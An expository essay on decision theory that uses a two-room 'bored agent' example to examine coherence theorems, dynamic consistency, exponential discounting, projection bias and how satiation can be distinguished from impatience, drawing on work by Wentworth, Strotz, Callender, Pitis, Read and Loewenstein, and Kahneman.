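An optimal agent always moves to a state with the highest V. Suppose that from one state it chooses x when it could have had y, and from another it chooses y when it could have had x. Both choices can be optimal only if x and y have equal V, so the final states it goes on to reach from x and from y must have equal value. If such equalities connect every final state to every other, the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case nothing the agent does matters. Wentworth proves that this is true of exactly those policies.

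His example is a policy that always stays put in a world where the agent can move to any state at any step. Whatever state the agent is in, it stays there when it could move to any other, so each state must be at least as good as every other.

Alternating between the two rooms fares no better. At the last step, the agent moves to B if it is in A and to A if it is in B. Both moves can be optimal only if the two rooms are equally good places to end up. If the agent's final money counts too, the fees make alternating worse than staying. Over three periods, an agent that stays in A ends there with all its money, while one that goes to B and back ends there with 2 less, so by this standard it has paid the doorkeeper for nothing.

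Wentworth accepts that rewards at earlier steps would undo the result. If we could choose those rewards freely, we could reward the agent at each step for whatever it does, by enough to outweigh anything later, and any policy would be optimal. This is essentially Shah's construction. Wentworth argues that coherence should mean maximising utility over something in particular. Coherence becomes a real constraint when an agent acts now to influence something far off, as when a person saves for retirement.

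This amounts to ruling out in advance what a bored agent cares about, which is how each period goes rather than where it ends up. The theorem gives a good reason not to describe the agent as making long-range plans about rooms, but it gives no reason to call the agent irrational.

The restriction is also weaker than it seems, because it depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the state includes the room, the duration and a running total of the agent's enjoyment minus fees. Only the final state has value, as Wentworth's theorem requires, and the agent wants the total to be as high as possible when time runs out. Its best plan is the same as before, and the theorem does not rule it out. Similarly, if the state includes a diary of everywhere the agent has been, the π-following agent can value a diary that matches the digits.

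Commenters on the post make a related complaint. One argues that Wentworth has assumed most of what coherence theorems set out to prove, since those theorems usually start from preferences and derive a utility function over outcomes. The same commenter adds that any system can look as if it is steering towards some distant result if the world is described strangely enough. Wentworth presents his theorem as a toy and notes that it omits uncertainty. The proof would fail if the agent couldn't be sure what state it was in.

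### Which differences may count

Limiting utility to the final state excludes too much if states are sparse and too little if they are rich. As Gustafsson reports it, the philosopher John Broome instead proposes treating two outcomes as different if and only if it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other. This differs from Gustafsson's own rule only if some outcomes are so unlike that it is irrational to rank them at all. Broome's principle would then treat them as the same, while Gustafsson's treats them as different because indifference between them isn't rationally required.

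An example of Broome's shows how such a rule works. A man prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences look cyclic, but he explains that staying at home makes him a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, and not if he could have gone to Rome. Gustafsson accepts cowardice as a difference that the man may care about. A difference only in what the alternative was would not count. If the man says he would still prefer mountaineering even if staying at home did not make him a coward, his preferences form a true cycle and a trader can money-pump him.

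The professor does badly under this rule. She ends with the same contract she started with, and to distinguish her final position from her first, she must claim to value having paid for it. Boredom easily satisfies the rule, because the third hour in a waiting room is more unpleasant than the first.

Small differences in duration raise a puzzle, though. Suppose a patient in the waiting room can feel a difference in tedium between two waits only if their lengths differ by at least ten minutes. She can't distinguish a wait of 20 minutes from one of 21, so reason arguably requires her to be indifferent between them, and the rule would treat them as the same outcome. It would do the same with 21 and 22, and so on, until an hour's wait was the same outcome as no wait at all. Gustafsson discusses this problem with cups of coffee that differ by one lump of sugar, and his solution also works here.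 The patient can distinguish 20 minutes from 30 but not 21 from 30, which gives her an indirect way to tell 20 from 21, so the rule treats them as different outcomes.

It also seems rationally permissible to care about duration for reasons other than how it feels. The woman who wants a life with several jobs can't appeal to tedium, but it would be bold to claim that reason requires her to be indifferent between a varied life and a uniform one. The agent that follows the digits of π is a more doubtful case. Most people would see no point in its preference, though a number-lover might find such a life charming, but that doesn't show the preference is irrational.

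The formal theory can't decide these cases, so someone has to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate. Broome's principle brings those questions back. Gustafsson admits that restricting what people may rationally prefer departs from a purely formal approach, and he cites Broome's argument that without some such restriction the requirements of rationality would not constrain anyone. If agents may decide for themselves which differences count, Shah's construction works and everyone is coherent. If someone else decides, then calling an agent incoherent is partly a criticism of what it cares about, and the agent can dispute it.

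Someone who wants to describe an agent rather than judge it can take a more modest course and settle what goes into the state before looking at the behaviour. If the state records only the room and the duration, and the agent's future has no fixed end, then an agent that leaves A after two periods on one visit should do the same on the next, unless it is indifferent between leaving and staying. Over the first eight digits, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, the π-following agent stays in A for two periods on its first visit and three on its second. No utility based only on room and duration can make that its single best plan. This refutes a hypothesis about what the agent values without requiring a view about whether it ought to value something else.

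Strange preferences over histories may also be less of a problem in practice than in theory. AI Impacts suggests that an agent that removes its inconsistencies will probably end up with preferences close to its original ones. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a taste for some exact sequence of trades. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that the agent notices the inconsistency, has enough to lose from it, and can change its own preferences. If it is right, an agent that tires of rooms in a slightly erratic way would come to tire of them in a consistent way.

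## Whether the agent keeps to its own plans

With four periods to spend, the two-room agent keeps to its plan, even though it ranks A above B when it arrives and B above A one period later. It plans A, B, A, B, which is worth 32. The best plan that keeps it in A for a second period is A, A, B, A, which is worth 31. After the first period, it has already received the 10 from A under either plan, so it compares 22 for B, A, B with 21 for A, B, A. The margin is still 1, so it moves to B as planned.

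This is true of any agent whose flows depend on duration counted from entry. Let U₀ be the value of a history seen from the start, and U_t the value of what is left of it at time t. Then

U₀ = (the discounted flows before t) + δᵗ·U_t.

By time t the first term is fixed, so the continuation that maximizes U₀ also maximizes U_t. The flows may depend on the past in any way, as long as the agent assigns the same flow to the same period whenever it considers it. For example, a second straight period in A has n = 1 whether the agent considers it a week ahead or on the day. Dynamic consistency therefore follows from how the flows are defined, whereas Haskell had to assume it as an axiom.

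It no longer follows if value falls with distance from the moment of decision, because the clock then restarts at every choice. Suppose an agent gives weight 1 to the present period, 0.5 to the next and 0.4 to the one after that. It can have 10 at time 1 or 15 at time 2:

| Judged at | 10 at time 1 | 15 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |
| Time 1 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

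At time 0 the agent plans to wait for the larger prize. At time 1 it takes the smaller one, although it has learned nothing new and both prizes are as good as it expected.

Boredom would also make the agent break its plans if it counted duration from its latest decision. An agent that restarts the count at each choice always treats A as fresh, and when both rooms are fresh, the best plan is to alternate between them, starting with A. It therefore stays in A for one more period, planning to leave afterward. It reasons the same way in every later period, so it never leaves. The original agent knows that a second period in A gives only 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying for that period and then leaving is worth 76.1, while leaving at once is worth 78.9, so it leaves at once.

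### Which discounting keeps plans intact

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz found the general condition for an agent to keep to its plans. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise her plan at any moment. He separated two reasons why she might give a future date more or less weight. Champagne on 26 September may matter to her because of how far away the date is, or because it is her birthday. Only the weight that comes from distance changes as the day approaches.

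Strotz proved that she is sure to confirm her plan only if the weight for distance falls at a constant rate, so that a period t steps ahead has weight δᵗ. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it is in 1957. In the example above, the weight falls by a half over the first step and by only a fifth over the second. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the agent would prefer the larger prize at both times, by 9.6 to 8 and then by 12 to 10. With 1, 0.5 and 0.25, it would prefer the smaller prize at both times. (Uneven weights don't upset every plan. If the later prize were 30 instead of 15, the original weights would favour it at both times.)

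Strotz's result does not require separability over time. Towards the end of the article, he lets the utility of a period depend in any way on consumption at other dates, provided that it does not depend on the present date. The passage of time then only multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. So satiation and constant discounting together never make an agent abandon a plan. But restarting the count of duration at each decision makes utility depend on the present date, which violates Strotz's condition.

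### From temporal neutrality to constant discounting

Economists came to treat constant discounting as the rational way to discount largely because of Strotz's result. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, argues that the usual evidence against people who discount in other ways is incomplete. In the standard experiment, a person chooses between $100 now and $120 in a week, and also between $100 in a year and $120 in a year and a week. Many people take the $100 in the first choice and wait for the $120 in the second. But they give both answers on the same day, so a person who chose to wait in the second has changed her mind only if she takes the $100 when the year is up.

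Callender, adapting definitions from the economist Yoram Halevy, therefore distinguishes three conditions on how someone compares two dated rewards:

- Stationarity, Koopmans's condition applied to single rewards: delaying both by the same amount does not change today's comparison.
- Consistency: the comparison stays the same as the day of judgement moves forward and the rewards keep their dates.
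- Invariance: moving the day of judgement and both rewards by the same amount does not change the comparison.

The weights 1, 0.5 and 0.4 violate stationarity, because at time 0 the agent would take 10 now over 15 one period later, but would wait for the 15 if both prizes came a period later. If the weights depend on distance from the present, invariance holds but consistency fails, as in the table. If the weights are fixed to times 0, 1 and 2, the agent still compares 5 with 6 at time 1 and waits, so its choices are consistent but invariance fails.

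Any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. Suppose that on Monday someone is indifferent between a small reward on Wednesday and a large one on Friday. Invariance implies that on Tuesday she will be indifferent between the small reward on Thursday and the large one on Saturday. Consistency implies that she is also indifferent between those two options on Monday. Delaying both rewards by a day therefore doesn't change her Monday preference, as stationarity requires.

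Callender derives both premises, consistency and invariance, from temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good has no importance in itself. Consistency follows if it doesn't matter whether an event is past, present or future, and invariance follows if its calendar date doesn't matter. Together the premises give stationarity, which yields weights of the form δᵗ when combined with standard axioms for the utility of dated rewards. The argument does not determine the size of δ, and it even allows no discounting at all.

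Invariance looks false as it stands, since birthdays and anniversaries matter. A defender can say that only pure preferences about time have to obey it, but these are hard to isolate. Miller, Norton and Latham, in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, examine whether anyone can cleanly separate pure from impure preferences. A longer draft of Callender's paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, compares the problem to not wanting to go to a baseball game because the stadium is too far away. The distance matters because of the traffic, and it is unclear whether any dislike of distance would remain without the traffic.

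Callender prefers a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele, which includes whatever is special about a date in the description of the good. Birthday champagne is then a different good from champagne on another day. Invariance is still a substantial premise, because many people violated it in the experiments he cites.

The same reply works for the bored agent. If the goods are "a period in A" and "a period in B", the agent violates both invariance and stationarity, since its ranking changes after a period in A. It still satisfies consistency, because it knows on arrival how it will rank them later. If "A on arrival" and "A for a second straight period" are different goods, invariance holds again. Temporal neutrality forbids caring about a date in itself but allows the agent to care about what it did just before, so it gives no reason to criticise boredom.

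The draft also gives an example in which enjoyment never falls. Someone never wants fish at two meals in a row, even though she would enjoy the second as much as the first. She may prefer fish-vegetables-fish to vegetables-fish-vegetables, but reverse that ranking if both follow a meal of fish, which violates stationarity. Wanting a pattern in one's diet doesn't seem irrational, so stationarity has little appeal of its own.

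Some critics also dispute that an agent must be consistent. Defenders of consistency often point out that a trader could exploit an agent that reverses its preferences, much as in a money pump. In response, the draft gives the example of someone who discounts by 5 per cent at every step except one, where she discounts by 4.99 per cent. She can be exploited in principle, but only if someone is waiting to take advantage of the difference. The more serious objection is that people change, and a person is not obviously irrational for dropping a plan that no longer suits her.

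### A change of taste without a change of plan

Callender once preferred chocolate ice cream to coffee and now prefers coffee. If he had ordered years of chocolate in advance, he would now want to cancel the order, because he didn't foresee the change. A woman might take a job expecting to tire of it in five years, and leave in the fifth. Her taste has also changed, but she has kept to her plan.

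A plan survives a change of taste only if the agent foresees the new taste and judges the later period by it. Ulysses met only the first condition. He knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, and he had his crew tie him to the mast because he didn't want to act on that desire. The bored agent meets both conditions. On arrival in A, it values a second straight period there at 5, which is exactly what that period will be worth to it when it comes.

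In the two-prize case, the agent's tastes don't change. The prizes are worth 10 and 15 throughout, and only the weights on them change. Strotz describes someone in this position as a different person each day, with the old discount function shifted forward.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

When an agent's plans reverse, economists call it naive if it expects to carry out whatever plan now looks best, and sophisticated if it predicts its later choices correctly. Suppose the agent with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.4 can take a prize of 5.5 at time 0 instead of going on to the choice between 10 and 15. The naive agent expects to wait for the 15, which is worth 6 to it now, so it turns down the 5.5. At time 1 it takes the 10, which was worth only 5 to it at time 0. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 5.5.

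Strotz calls the sophisticated agent's strategy consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those it will follow. The alternative is precommitment, in which the agent removes the later choice or attaches a penalty to it. If a lock could force the agent to wait for the 15, a sophisticated agent with no other option would give up as much as 1 for it at time 0, the difference between 6 and 5. Strotz had his nine-month academic salary paid over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

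A bored agent that foresees its boredom would give up nothing to lock in its plan, because its later choices will be the ones it now wants to make. A sophisticated agent of either kind can therefore make a plan that it will follow, but the discounting agent may have to settle for one that it considers second best.

### Judging future enjoyment by present appetite

The bored agent's steadiness depends on predicting its boredom correctly. People often get this wrong. They understand that they will tire of something but underestimate how much, because they expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this projection bias. Baucells and Sarin build it into their model with a number π between 0 and 1:

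predicted satiation = π × present satiation + (1 − π) × actual future satiation.

Baucells and Sarin illustrate the bias with a hungry shopper who divides a budget of 100 between two goods for the next ten days. She will get tired of the first good but not the second. Without the bias, she buys 25 units of the first and 75 of the second, and her predicted and actual utility are both 18.2. With the bias at π = 1, she buys 50 of each and expects a utility of 22.4, but gets 17.0. Baucells and Sarin use the same idea to explain why skiers buy ten passes at the start of the season and fail to use them all.

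The bias could lead an agent into a bad contract, as the two-room example shows. Suppose room A now costs 4 units of utility per period and B is free. On arrival, the agent can instead pay 10 for four periods in A, but it must then stay for all four. Alternating between the rooms at the ordinary price gives 32 − 8 = 24 over four periods. The prepaid stay gives 18.75 − 10 = 8.75, because the flow from A halves each period as before. But an agent that fully projects its present freshness expects 10 in every period, for a total of 40 − 10 = 30, so it prepays. In the second period it gets 5 from A when it could have had 6 from B, and the flow from A then falls to 2.5 and 1.25.

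A milder bias may do no harm here. If the agent predicts each flow in A as a weighted average of the present and actual flows, with weight π on the present one, it expects 8.75 + 21.25π from the contract. This exceeds 24 only if π is above about 0.72.

The bias also works in the other direction. After one period in A, a further period there would give 5. Suppose someone then offers the agent a ticket for A that it can use after a period in B. With a full bias, the agent expects 5 from the ticket and refuses to pay 6, although A will have recovered by then and will give 10. Baucells and Sarin mention people who, just after Thanksgiving dinner, find the idea of turkey at Christmas unappealing.

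The agent that regrets its contract made a mistaken forecast, but its preferences over the flows never changed. The naive discounter knew exactly how good each prize would be and wrongly predicted which one it would choose. Precommitment therefore helps the discounter, but it trapped the first agent in A. That agent needed a better forecast or the freedom to leave.

### Work, play and rewards that depend on the past

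Plans can also reverse when each of an agent's aims, taken separately, uses a constant discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. Play gives 0.5 on the day, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up its value for play and its value for work:

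| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, playing today is worth more than working today (0.5 against 0.3), but working tomorrow is worth more than playing tomorrow (0.27 against 0.25). When tomorrow comes, the agent faces the first comparison again, and it plays. If it keeps replanning, it plays every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

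Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He requires the combined preference and each separate preference to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and dynamic consistency. If two prospects rank equally under every objective, they must also rank equally under the combined preference. Given two further technical conditions, no combined preference can meet these requirements for every set of objectives with different discount factors.

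By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose a change to tomorrow's prospects raises the first objective's value by x, as judged tomorrow, and leaves the second's unchanged. Tomorrow's combined value then rises by w₁·x. If the combined preference has discount factor δ, today's combined value rises by δ·w₁·x. But the first objective discounts the change by its own factor δ₁, so this rise must also equal w₁·δ₁·x. Hence δ = δ₁. The same argument for the second objective gives δ = δ₂, which is impossible if δ₁ and δ₂ differ.

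Pitis avoids the problem by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective i by δᵢ/δ. The theorem does not fix the combined factor δ, and Pitis treats the choice as an unsettled question about values. With δ = 1, the weights for play and work start at 1 and 1 and become 0.5 and 0.9 on the second day. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. On the third day play is worth 0.125 and work 0.243, and the ratio of work's value to play's keeps growing. The agent plays once and works from then on, as it planned.

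The rewards now depend on more than today's action, but the agent doesn't have to remember its whole history. Pitis makes the rewards Markov again by adding one number to the state for each objective, the product of the factors δᵢ/δ so far. When the discount factors are constant, as here, these numbers depend only on how many days have passed since the agent made its plan, so the agent just has to count days from that date and never reset the count.

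The reward for play halves each day, as the flow in room A did, but not because the agent has tired of playing. Its first-day self cared little about later play, and the shrinking weights make every later self act on that preference. Pitis accepts that this gives the first period a kind of dictatorship. It is hard to see why the first day should have that authority, especially if each period stands for a new generation. The bored agent's first self has no such power over its later selves, since they would have chosen the same plan anyway.

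As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually forgets its earlier weights. After each step, its new weight is η times the updated weight plus (1 − η) times the original weight. The agent follows the first day's plan permanently if η = 1 and starts afresh every day if η = 0.

He tries this on an agent whose tastes shift over the first ten days towards a kind of play that is rewarding only after nine days without any. With η = 0, the agent plays for five days and then on every tenth day, a plan worth 2.635 judged on the first day. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays on every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same standard. The best plan by that standard is worth 3.200, so the plan with η = 0.9 is only about 3 per cent worse, and the later selves eventually get to play.

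## Whether satiation can be told apart from discounting

Satiation and discounting can give an unbroken stay the same total, as the room with halving flows showed at the start. To see how the two combine, suppose an agent enters a room, gets a flow of v in the first period, and stays forever. After n periods, satiation has multiplied the flow by λⁿ and discounting has multiplied its weight by δⁿ, so on arrival the stay is worth

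v + v·(δλ) + v·(δλ)² + … = v/(1 − δλ).

The value of the stay depends on δ and λ only through their product. With δ = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, the product is 0.76 and the stay is worth 4.17v. An agent that never tires of the room but has a discount factor of 0.76 also values the stay at 4.17v. The two agents agree on shorter stays too, since both value the first T periods at v·(1 − 0.76ᵀ)/0.24. An observer can therefore learn the product from these values, but not whether the agent is impatient or easily bored.

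### Choices that separate them

Suppose both agents must first wait for three periods in the empty corridor, where the flow is 0. The bored agent is still fresh when it enters, so the wait multiplies the value of its stay by 0.95³, which gives 3.57v. For the impatient agent the multiplier is 0.76³, which gives 1.83v. Choices between gambles can reveal these multipliers. The bored agent is indifferent between the delayed stay and a gamble that gives it an 86 per cent chance of an immediate stay and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. The impatient agent is indifferent when that chance is 44 per cent. For each agent, the cube root of this probability is δ, and dividing 0.76 by δ gives λ.

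A break in the stay also separates them, but the result depends on whether the bored agent recovers while it is away:

| Option | Bored, recovers fully | Bored, doesn't recover | Impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless stay from now | 4.17v | 4.17v | 4.17v |
| The same stay, three periods later | 3.57v | 3.57v | 1.83v |
| One period in the room, one in the corridor, then back for good | 4.76v | 4.01v | 3.41v |

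The agent that recovers would give up as much as 0.59v to have its stay interrupted. The impatient agent would give up nothing, since an interruption only loses it a period in the room. So an agent that chooses an empty period over a pleasant one is showing satiation, which we can tell without any calculation. But an agent that satiates won't always make that choice, as the middle column shows.

Offering an agent a choice after it has spent some time away from a room can show how quickly it recovers. The choice is between one period in the old room and a chance of one period in a fresh room that is just as good. Both would happen now, so δ doesn't affect the choice. The same test works in the middle of a stay. With λ = 0.8, an agent that has spent two periods in the room should find a third as good as a 64 per cent chance of one period in a fresh room, whereas an agent that never tires would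 give up the third period only if the fresh room were certain.

The delayed start has a weakness that the question in mid-stay does not, because the person may adapt while she waits. Baucells and Bellezza (2016), in *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, model the utility of an event as the value of consumption above a reference point, multiplied by a discount for distance in time. The discount applies before and after the event but not during it. The reference point adjusts like the habit level in Baucells and Sarin's model, and it starts to move as soon as the person looks forward to the event, so someone who spends a week imagining dinner at a good restaurant is partly used to it by the time she sits down.

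Suppose the bored agent imagines the room throughout its three-period wait and gets used to it as fast as if it were there. In a simple version of the model, where value equals the excess over the reference point, its first real period gives only 0.8³·v. Ignoring any pleasure from anticipation, the delayed stay is worth 1.83v, exactly what it is worth to the impatient agent. An observer who assumed that the agent would not yet be used to the room when it arrived would mistake all of its boredom for impatience.

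### Rewards that lose value after the agent has them

Satiation lowers the value of the next reward, while depreciation lowers the value of rewards the agent already has, as a car loses value after someone buys it. The two are easy to confuse, but depreciation at a fixed rate doesn't change the agent's choices.

Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, give the example of an employee who travels to buy used cars for a dealership. The employee wants the cars in stock to be worth as much as possible, period after period, over a discounted future. Let r_k be the reward from period k, and let γ be the factor by which it shrinks in each later period. In period n the reward is still worth r_k·γⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the employee discounts that period by δⁿ. Over its whole life, the reward therefore contributes

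δᵏ·r_k·(1 + δγ + (δγ)² + …) = δᵏ·r_k/(1 − δγ).

The multiplier 1/(1 − δγ) is the same for every reward, whenever it arrives, so the total is the ordinary discounted sum times a constant. With δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.8, the constant is 4.17, the same figure as for the endless stay, because each reward now behaves like a fading stay that continues wherever the agent goes.

Dohmen and Trivedi prove this for Markov decision problems in general. Their theorem implies that depreciation makes the employee neither bolder nor more cautious about driving to a town where good cars are valuable but hard to find. They find that depreciation also leaves the best choice unchanged when an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, because it multiplies every average by 1/(1 − γ). An agent that collects 10 per period in room A and 6 in room B therefore stays in A, whether or not its rewards depreciate.

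This holds only if all rewards depreciate at the same rate and the future is endless. If rewards from A had γ = 0.5 and those from B had γ = 0.8, a period in A would be worth 19 and one in B would be worth 25, so the agent would move to B. With γ = 0.8 for both, an agent with an endless future that can have 10 now or 15 next period waits for the 15. If next period is its last, the agent takes the 10, which counts in both periods and is worth 17.6, while the 15 counts only in the last period and is worth 14.25.

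### When the stay might end

Uncertainty about whether the stay will continue adds a third factor. If the stay continues from each period to the next with probability p, and otherwise the agent moves to the corridor permanently, the stay is worth v/(1 − δλp). The agent may therefore seem impatient or bored when it only expects to be forced out.

A delayed start helps only if the observer knows when the risk begins. If eviction is possible only after the agent moves in, a three-period wait multiplies the value by δ³, as before. If the building might close at any time, the multiplier is (δp)³, and the observer will mistake the risk for impatience. The observer could try to measure p separately by offering bets on whether the stay will continue.

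Suppose the agent is indifferent between a prize that it gets if the stay ends next period and the same prize if the stay continues. The obvious reading is that it thinks the two equally likely. But it may think continuing twice as likely as ending and find the prize half as useful in that case, as someone might with a set of suitcases. Give the prize a utility of 1 if the stay ends. The two readings are then

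½·1 = ½·1 and ⅓·1 = ⅔·½.

More bets of this kind won't show whether the agent is satiating or discounting, because doubling the odds of a state of nature and halving all utilities in that state leaves the ranking of every bet unchanged.

A mistake about the odds of continuing also leads to a mistake about satiation. Suppose the observer knows that δ = 0.95 and has inferred from the value of the stay that δλp = 0.38. If the odds of continuing are even, λ is 0.8. If they are 2 to 1 in favor, λ is 0.6, which means the agent is tiring twice as fast.

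The statistician Leonard Savage, who showed how to derive probabilities from choices among bets, assumed that a prize has the same utility in every state of nature. That assumption selects the even odds, but the bets themselves can't confirm it. The economist Jacques Drèze considered agents that can influence which state occurs. If an agent tries harder to end its stay when it is promised the prize whatever happens, the prize is probably worth more to it after the stay. The paper on state-dependent preferences mentioned at the start, by Edi Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, also uses choices under hypothetical probabilities. If the agent with the suitcases were told to suppose that the odds are even, it would choose to receive the prize if the stay ends. An observer can infer the utilities from such choices, and then infer the odds from the agent's actual bets. This works only if the agent can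 answer hypothetical questions reliably. If the observer knows p from another source, and the agent believes the same figure, the observer can infer the utilities from the actual bets alone.

### How much variety people choose

Discounting doesn't affect a choice between options with the same delay, such as which of two snacks to eat next Tuesday, because δ cancels out. A preference for a different snack each week must have another cause, and satiation is the natural candidate.

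The psychologist Itamar Simonson had students choose three snacks to eat on three different days. When they chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks. When they chose each snack on the day, only 9 per cent did. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, repeated this with 378 students in 16 classes, who chose from six snacks at weekly intervals. Those who chose in advance picked 2.27 different kinds on average, against 1.61 for those who chose week by week. (One sentence in the article swaps the two groups, but its table of results is clear.)

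The other groups in the experiment tested explanations that would make both patterns sensible. Letting students taste everything before they chose in advance made no difference (2.29 kinds), which counts against the idea that they hedge because they don't know what they like. Promising them a taste of everything afterwards, which removed any need to experiment, made no significant difference either (2.14). Students who chose weekly still picked only 1.66 kinds when reminded of their earlier choices, so it doesn't seem that they want variety but forget what they had.

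Read and Loewenstein conclude that people overestimate how tired of a snack they will be a week later. Among students who picked two kinds of snack, 65 per cent of those choosing in advance put the odd one in the middle, as an agent that gets bored would, compared with 28 per cent of those choosing weekly. The researchers also asked 84 students on the later days whether they would rather have a different snack from the one they had chosen. Of the 37 who changed their minds, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned.

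An experiment in which 122 graduate students made hypothetical choices suggests that people pay too little attention to the time between snacks. Students who planned only for three consecutive weeks picked an average of 2.17 kinds of snack. Others planned first for three consecutive days, picking 2.32 kinds, and then for three consecutive weeks, picking 1.90. When 61 undergraduates made real choices, the difference between the two weekly plans was similar in size but not statistically significant (2.29 kinds for those who planned only for weeks and 2.00 for those who planned for days first).

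Satiation doesn't fully explain why people choose variety, as Read and Loewenstein found in a Halloween experiment. Thirteen children could take two chocolate bars from one house, and all took two different kinds. Another 25 could take one bar from each of two neighbouring houses, and only 12 took different kinds. The visits were less than a minute apart, and the children had no chance to eat anything in between. The numbers are small, but neither satiation nor discounting can easily explain the difference. People seem to choose more variety when they see their choices as a set.

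A satiation factor inferred from plans made in advance will therefore be too low. Choices made on the day are better evidence, but they also reflect recovery. Someone who picks the same snack every week may have recovered from the last one by the time they choose again. A shopper who wants variety in a pair but not in single items can also be exploited. Read and Loewenstein describe one who pays to swap her chocolate bar for a second orange, then thinks of her two oranges as a pair and pays to swap one back for the chocolate bar. The agent in the two rooms avoids this because it values the whole sequence every time.

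These experiments measured only choices. Read and three co-authors also measured enjoyment in *Which Is Better* (2001), where people chose audio tracks to hear one after another. People liked the sets with little variety most, but were more likely to choose varied sets when they chose everything at once. *Is variety the spice of life?* (2011) reports that studies consistently find that people predict more taste for variety than they show. But variety may add more to enjoyment than some of this research implies. In *A Variety of Effects*, Brown and Feinberg (2004) re-analysed an earlier study and found that variety affected enjoyment more strongly than the original analysis had shown. They agree that people remember varied sequences too fondly, and suggest this could happen if memory depends more on the experience itself than on the set of options someone had.

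### What people remember of a long experience

An observer might instead ask the agent how good a stay was once it is over. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, review experiments in which the length of an experience had almost no effect on such judgements. In one, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, as did 65 per cent of the 37 new people in a repetition of the experiment.

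The memory of an episode seemed to depend on the average of the pain at its worst moment and at its end. Of the 32 people, 21 reported that their pain fell noticeably in the last 30 seconds, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average on a scale of 0 to 14. Of these 21, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with only 5 of the other 11.

The same thing happened with patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. They rated their pain every minute and later judged the procedure as a whole. The procedure lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13, yet the overall judgement had a correlation of just 0.03 with its length, compared with 0.67 with the average of the worst and last pain ratings. In a later trial with 682 patients, the researchers left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients,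 less painful than what came before, and this group remembered the procedure as less unpleasant.

If the longer cold-water trial had higher total flow utility, its last 30 seconds must have had positive utility. The pain ratings contradict this, and everyone took their hand out as soon as they could. People did choose the longer trial, but their choice shows which memory they disliked less, not how they value time in cold water. When researchers described a longer and a shorter trial side by side, people almost always chose the shorter one, so they do care about duration when they notice it.

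In room A, where the flow halves each period, the average of peak and end is 10 after one period, 7.5 after two and 5.6 after four, although the total keeps rising. An agent that remembered its stays this way would rate the longest one worst, even if it had nowhere better to go. Its ratings would show that the flow had fallen, since a constant flow of 10 is remembered as 10 however long it lasts, but they would be a poor guide to how long the agent should have stayed. Kahneman and colleagues also caution that the experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none mixed pleasure with pain, which makes them very different from a ten-year job.

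### When moments can be added up

Kahneman and colleagues propose measuring the flow directly, by asking people how they feel as they go along. They call this instant utility, and ask when the total for an experience is the sum of its moments. Three conditions are enough, apart from technical ones:

- Adding a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, doesn't change the total.
- Raising the utility of any moment doesn't lower the total.
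- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

The last condition applies to how moments feel, not to what happens in them, so it differs from the separability over time that the bored agent violates. Kahneman and colleagues accept that separability fails for activities, since a long walk may appeal less after a morning of tennis. But if the ratings for the afternoon already reflect the walker's tired legs, the morning's tennis doesn't need to be counted again.

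In the two-room example, the ranking of A and B depends on the past, but a flow of 6 is better than a flow of 5 whatever came before. The agent can therefore add up its flows. This justifies the summing assumed in the earlier tables, at least for an agent that cares only about how its periods feel.

The theory also avoids confusing satiation with discounting, because it gives every moment the same weight. The ratings 10, 6, 10 and 10, 10, 6 therefore have equal totals. A decline in the ratings reflects satiation or something else that affects the feeling, and anyone who wants to discount must argue for it separately. Kahneman and colleagues think equal weighting fits experienced utility best, because no date is the right one from which to judge a finished experience.

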